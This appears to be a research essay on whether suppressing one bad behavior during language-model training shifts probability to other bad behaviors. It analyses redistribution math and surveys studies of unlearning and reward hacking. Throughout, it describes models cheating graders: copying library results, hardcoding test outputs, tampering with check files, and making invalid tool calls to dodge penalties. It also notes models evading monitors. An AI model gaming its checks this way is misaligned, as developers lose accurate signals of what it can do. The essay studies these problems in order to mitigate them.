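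They prove that if the retrained model would give a set of answers with probability ρ, and unlearning lowers that probability to α or less, the two models' distributions differ by at least ρ − α. For example, if the retrained model would answer "English" 40% of the time and the unlearned model does so at most 5% of the time, their distributions differ by at least 35 percentage points. A broader penalty catches paraphrases that a narrow one misses, but it also removes answers that should have stayed.

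Cong and colleagues therefore estimate how much the forget set contributed to each token's logit and subtract only that part when the model generates text. They train one small assistant model on the forget set and similar retained texts, and another on only the retained texts. They then subtract a multiple of the first assistant's logits and add back a multiple of the second's. On questions with such mixed support, this reduced leaked content by 22.2% compared with an earlier method that also adjusts logits.

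## Whether suppressing one bad behavior raises unseen ones

If penalties move probability to outputs that nobody has graded, a developer who trains a model out of one bad behavior might make others more common. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The probability taken from the penalized behavior must go somewhere.
2. Some of the behaviors that receive it are bad.
3. Those behaviors escape a penalty of their own.
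4. Nothing else in the training holds them down.

Premise 1 is true, but it doesn't tell us how large the increase is.

### How much a removed behavior can add

As a simple benchmark, suppose training removes a behavior with probability q and redistributes that probability proportionally, so the ratios between all other responses stay the same. Each of those responses then becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely.

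| Probability of the removed behavior | Growth factor | A one-in-a-million behavior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 in a million |
| 50% | 2 | 2 in a million |
| 99% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

Removing a rare behavior therefore has almost no effect on the probabilities of other behaviors, while removing one that dominates the model's responses can make a rare behavior a hundred times as likely. The calculation applies to each prompt separately. A behavior that appears in 1% of all responses may appear in 99% of the responses to one kind of request, and removing it makes the other responses to those requests 100 times as likely.

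Under this benchmark, removing one bad behavior can't raise the total probability of bad behavior. If the removed behavior had probability q and the other bad behaviors had a combined probability of b, the total changes from q + b to b/(1 − q), which is never larger. Expected harm can still rise if the remaining bad behaviors are much worse than the removed one. With q at 50% and b at one in a million, they would have to be more than 500,000 times as harmful.

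The same factor appears in the theory of reinforcement learning with a reference model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard formula for the policy that best balances reward against distance from the reference model:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If one behavior's reward becomes extremely low and all other rewards stay the same, the probability of everything else is multiplied by 1/(1 − q), where q is that behavior's probability under the old optimum. The value of q may be much higher than the behavior's probability before training.

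Gradient updates don't follow the benchmark exactly. With free logits, a small penalty step raises an unpenalized output's probability by more than the benchmark only if that probability is above the probability-weighted average for unpenalized outputs, so rare outputs end up below the benchmark. The table shows the result in the weather example when repeated small penalties push "sunny" from 60% to 1%.

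| | "rainy" | "foggy" | "purple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| Proportional redistribution | 74% | 22% | 2.5% |
| Softmax gradient | about 95% | about 3.5% | about 0.3% |

The probability of "rainy" more than triples, while the two rarer words end up less likely than they started. A rare behavior can exceed the benchmark only if something else raises its probability, such as a reward of its own or parameters it shares with the rewarded responses.

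### When the likely substitutes are also bad

Most of what a model writes is acceptable, so most substitutes for a bad response are too. Reward exploits are responses that earn a high reward without doing the task. For example, some language models that grade mathematics answers accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) searched 174,760 responses from a small open model for 14 kinds of exploit and found only 19 examples. If training removed one of these exploits from that model, nearly all the freed probability would go to ordinary attempts at the problem.

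The outputs that replace a penalized one are more often bad when the penalty targets one form of a behavior that has many. For this reason, unlearning can leave a fact intact in paraphrases. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) reports six kinds of cheating by a model rewarded for writing fast programs for graphics chips. The model could call an existing library function instead of writing its own program, or pass the library's result through a program that merely copied it. It could also add zeros to the data, or put its program in a branch that never ran. Several of these are the same cheat in different code, because the library still does the computation.

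Suppose a bad behavior takes ten forms, each with a probability of 5%, for a total of 50%. If training removes one form and redistributes its probability proportionally among all other outputs, each remaining form rises to 5.3%, while the total falls to 47.4%. After nine removals, the last form has a probability of 9.1%. Each removal makes the remaining forms more likely, even though the behavior as a whole becomes less likely.

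Tehrani and colleagues therefore designed their checks to detect the behavior. One check traces the code to determine whether it can reach a custom program. A second language model then looks for known cheats, and can also flag a suspicious response as an unknown type of cheat.

Substitutes are also worse when the task is too hard for the model. *Kevin* (2025), which also trained models to write programs for graphics chips, found frequent cheating in a small model that could rarely produce a correct program. The cheats were probably the only responses that earned a reward, so training reinforced them strongly. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs, each with one run on easy problems and one on hard problems. In seven pairs, an exploit spread in the hard run but not in the easy run, and the reverse never happened. Before training, the model solved the hard problems in only one or two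 of eight attempts. It solved the easy ones in five to seven of eight, so correct answers were the likely alternative to an exploit on those problems.

Resemblance between rewarded and penalized responses can matter too, as in the refusal experiment, where rewarding one refusal over another led to harmful compliance.

### Whether a rising behavior gets its own penalty

As a behavior becomes more common, training becomes more likely to sample it. The runs by Lyu and colleagues used 256 responses per step for 300 steps, or 76,800 responses. A behavior with a constant probability of one in a million would have a 7% chance of appearing at least once during such a run. A hundredfold increase like the one in the benchmark table, to a constant one in 10,000, would raise that chance to over 99.9%.

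The behavior can still escape if training ends soon after the increase, or if the training data lack the prompts that trigger it.

Sampling also helps only if the grader gives the behavior a low score. If the grader accepts an exploit, sampling allows it to spread. Lyu and colleagues define an exploit's exposure as the expected number of rewarded examples per step, which is the number of responses per step, times the exploit's probability, times the share that the grader wrongly accepts. In all 12 of their main runs where an exploit spread, the first to spread had the highest exposure at the start.

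For these runs, Lyu and colleagues had added examples of the exploits to the fine-tuning data because the original model produced them too rarely. In control runs without these examples, no exploit spread within 300 steps.

A grader that looks for new bad behaviors during training can also miss rare ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model read 32 responses every five steps, two from each of 16 prompts, and proposed penalties for behaviors that the reward model seemed to favor. Each proposal needed evidence from at least two prompts. The sample would contain such evidence about 84% of the time for a behavior that appeared at random in 10% of responses, but only about 4% of the time for one that appeared in 1%. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking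 During RL* notes that training against a monitor could also lead to evasive behavior.

A response can also escape a penalty if it is left out of the grading. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which covers a coding model made by Cursor. The model calls tools to read files or run commands, and its developers originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded response could not receive a negative reward.

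Redistribution alone can produce this effect. Suppose the model fails a hard task 80% of the time, solves it 10% of the time and produces a broken call the other 10%. A failure earns −1, a success earns 1, and the baseline is the average reward of the graded attempts. With free logits, the average update changes the log-probabilities by:

- +0.30η for a success
- +0.12η for a broken call
- −0.05η for a failure

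Broken calls become more likely even though no update rewards them. The developers fixed this by including the broken calls as negative examples. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports a related fault in another training system, where the grader penalized invalid tool use too weakly and contributed to repeated collapses in reward.

### Searching for rare bad outputs

Instead of waiting for a bad response to appear, training can search for it. Zhao and colleagues do this with a method called RePULSe, which they used in the two-token experiment described at the beginning. It trains a second language model to imitate the main model's worst responses, then penalizes the main model for them. The second model's target is:

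σ(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(−β × r(x, y))

Here p is the main model's current probability, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly the search favors low rewards. The factor p keeps the search focused on responses the main model might give. With β = 1, a response with a probability of one in a million and a reward 10 points below every other response's would make up about 2% of the target distribution.

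The second model only approximates this target, so RePULSe corrects its samples with importance weights. Each step combines ordinary reinforcement learning on the main model's responses with gradient ascent on the bad responses.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, with responses limited to 20 and 100 tokens, respectively. The 20,000 training prompts included some designed to provoke bad responses. Zhao and colleagues counted a response as bad if its reward was below a threshold they had chosen by reading examples.

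On new prompts, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the frequency of bad responses than standard reinforcement learning did. In the smaller model, the advantage appeared only at low frequencies of bad responses. Every method was allowed the same number of samples, but RePULSe used half of them for the second model, so it made half as many updates to the main one. The trained models also seemed to resist an automated attack that adds an optimized string to the prompt, though this test used only ten prompts.

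RePULSe's advantage probably depends on the main model having nearly finished learning. With a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe fell far behind standard methods that had made twice as many passes over the data. RePULSe may also be harder to use on a model that rarely misbehaves, since the second model then has few bad responses to learn from. The search for bad responses relies on the reward model, so it can't find any that the reward model scores highly.

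The extra penalties apply to responses that have low probability under the main model, so they could also cause squeezing. This is less of a concern if the model's most likely response is acceptable.

### What else holds unseen behaviors down

Rewards for good responses can outweigh the effect of redistribution. Suppose training removes a behavior that had a probability of 50%, and nearly all the remaining responses are good. By the formula for the optimal policy, the probability of an unrewarded one-in-a-million behavior would double if nothing else changed. If the reward also multiplies the weight of every good response by ten, that probability instead falls to one in five million. The decrease can take a long time, though. In the twelve-output example, the probability of the rare bad output rose by about 45% before the growth of the good outputs pushed it back down.

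The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits how far the probability of unrewarded behaviors can drift. It does much less against a well-rewarded exploit, because the formula multiplies the exploit's weight by exp(R/β). In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models to score points in simulated versions of real regulations that had contained loopholes. In three of these simulations, penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point barely changed how many of the known loopholes it found. Sampling less randomly had the largest effect of the measures they tried, but it reduced the share found only from 70% to 57%.

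A penalty on one bad behavior may also limit others that training never samples. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the files that checked the answer, so a model could earn the reward by tampering with the files. After penalizing one model for tampering during training, they tested it on ordinary programming problems, where it could cheat in a different way, by writing the expected test results into its code. It cheated in 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on one benchmark and 3% on another, compared with 38% and 14% after training without penalties. The original model had cheated in only 3% of such solutions on the first benchmark, so the penalty limited the spread of cheating but didn't fully prevent it.

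### When one reward exploit follows another

Developers often fix one reward exploit and then find another. Redistribution may explain the second exploit, but the reward may also favor it, or the fix may have changed the grader in a way that created it.

Suppose a model initially gives genuine answers 98.9% of the time, exploit A 1% and exploit B 0.1%. Genuine answers earn no reward, but the grader accepts both exploits, which multiplies their weights in the optimal policy by 1,000. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

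| | Genuine answers | Exploit A | Exploit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Grader rewards A and B | 8% | 83% | 8% |
| Training rules out A, grader rewards B | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Training rules out A, B earns nothing | 99.9% | 0% | 0.101% |

Ruling out A makes B six times as common as it would be if both exploits still worked. Without a reward for B, the same fix would barely change how often B occurs, so B's rise from 0.1% to 50% depends on B still being rewarded.

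Lyu and colleagues came close to testing whether suppressing one bad behavior raises others. They repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one exploit from the start, and used exposure to predict which exploit would spread first instead. Their predictions were right in three of the four runs, while predictions based only on the grader's error rates were right in none. Because the rule applied from the start, the rejected exploit never became common, so suppressing it could not free a large share of probability. Even if it had started at 10% of responses, removing it would have made the others only 11% more likely. Continued reward must therefore explain most of the growth of the exploit that spread instead.

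One exploit can also replace another without any new rule. In three of four other runs, a second exploit that the grader accepted more often replaced the first one to spread. One exploit following another is therefore not by itself evidence that suppressing the first caused the second.

Liu and colleagues found a much longer sequence of loopholes. Whenever their model found one, they added a rule against it to the prompt and gave zero reward to responses that broke the rule. The model was still finding new loopholes after 100 rounds. The underlying objective stayed the same, and a plan earned extra reward if it beat the best earlier score, so training kept rewarding new exploits. Some later exploits used the same mechanism as earlier ones, reworded to comply with the new rules. Making the scoring penalties up to 20 times stronger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many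 of the known ones the model eventually found.

Lamparth and colleagues provide the clearest case of a fix causing a new problem. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and subtracted points for long responses. The responses became shorter but expressed more confidence, and the model's accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

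Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. The formula for the optimal policy suggests, more specifically, that confidence rises only because the penalty favors shorter responses, which tend to be more confident, perhaps because they leave out qualifications. The penalty lowers the reward of two equally long responses by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. On this account, confidence rises because the reward now favors different responses, not because suppressing one response spills over to all others.

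Baldo and colleagues used the exploits they had found to create about 15,000 new training pairs, retrained the reward model, and then trained a new language model with it. The new model also learned to exploit its reward, but mostly in different ways. Probability can't have moved from the old exploits to the new ones, because the two language models were trained separately. The new exploits must reflect weaknesses that remained in the reward model or that retraining introduced.

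In their main experiment, the method added 20 penalties over 200 steps to a model trained for counseling, for habits such as asking several questions at once. Most of the later habits were probably developing anyway, since a model trained without penalties had more of these habits at the end (over four per reply, compared with fewer than two). A list of successive exploits can therefore wrongly suggest that each fix created the next habit. Counting only the listed habits would miss any replacement that wasn't on the list, but the model trained with penalties also scored higher on a separate counseling benchmark, by 3.84 to 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 6.

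Changes in the model's ability can also produce new exploits. *Kevin* replaced its small model with a stronger one to prevent cheating. The stronger model then optimized only the simple parts of a program and left the important part to the existing library, so *Kevin* gave zero reward to any response that used the library's functions. The second exploit can't have gained probability from the first, because it appeared in a different model. Cursor reports that its later model Composer 2.5 found new exploits in artificial training tasks as it became more skilled.

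Jackson and colleagues describe another case, in which avoiding a penalty was enough to make a coding model ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The model received no penalty for code it hadn't written, and its rate of edits fell sharply until they changed the reward. As with the broken tool calls, penalties on failed attempts could have caused much of this shift. But they don't say which problem appeared first, so there is no evidence that fixing one led to the other.

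### The optimistic and pessimistic readings

On an optimistic view, a penalty mostly strengthens the outputs the model already prefers, which are usually acceptable. The softmax gives rare outputs less than a proportional share of the freed probability. A bad behavior that becomes common enough to matter will probably appear in a later batch, and training will then push it down if the grader scores it below average. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* criticizes policy gradients for penalizing any action that hasn't been shown to beat the model's average reward. This discourages exploration, but it also suppresses bad behaviors that score poorly.

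Several experiments fit this reading. When Khalifa and colleagues penalized tampering, it fell below 20% of responses, and the model solved more puzzles correctly. Their check detected any change to the files, so the model could not avoid the penalty by tampering in a different way. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models without training them further and found that blocking exploits reduced cheating from 6.5% of attempts to 0.8%. The models completed about 83% of the tasks either way. This suggests that they didn't find many other exploits, although they might have with further training.

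The pessimistic reading assumes that the model already prefers a bad behavior. If an exploit makes up 99% of the responses to some prompts, removing it leaves a lot of probability to redistribute, and the most likely alternatives may be other exploits or variants of the same one. Training will reinforce these if the grader accepts them. The optimistic argument relies on a growing behavior eventually being sampled, but here each accepted sample makes the exploit more common.

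Developers may also fail to notice the substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a fix worked or moved the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had not moved. Most of the experiments above likewise counted behaviors that someone had already identified.

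Both readings can be right about the same model on different prompts. The optimistic reading applies best when the model can do the task and the grader detects the whole range of bad behavior. Hard tasks with a grader that accepts several exploits fit the pessimistic reading better. To find out which applies, Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then testing their responses and measuring traits that the correction did not target.
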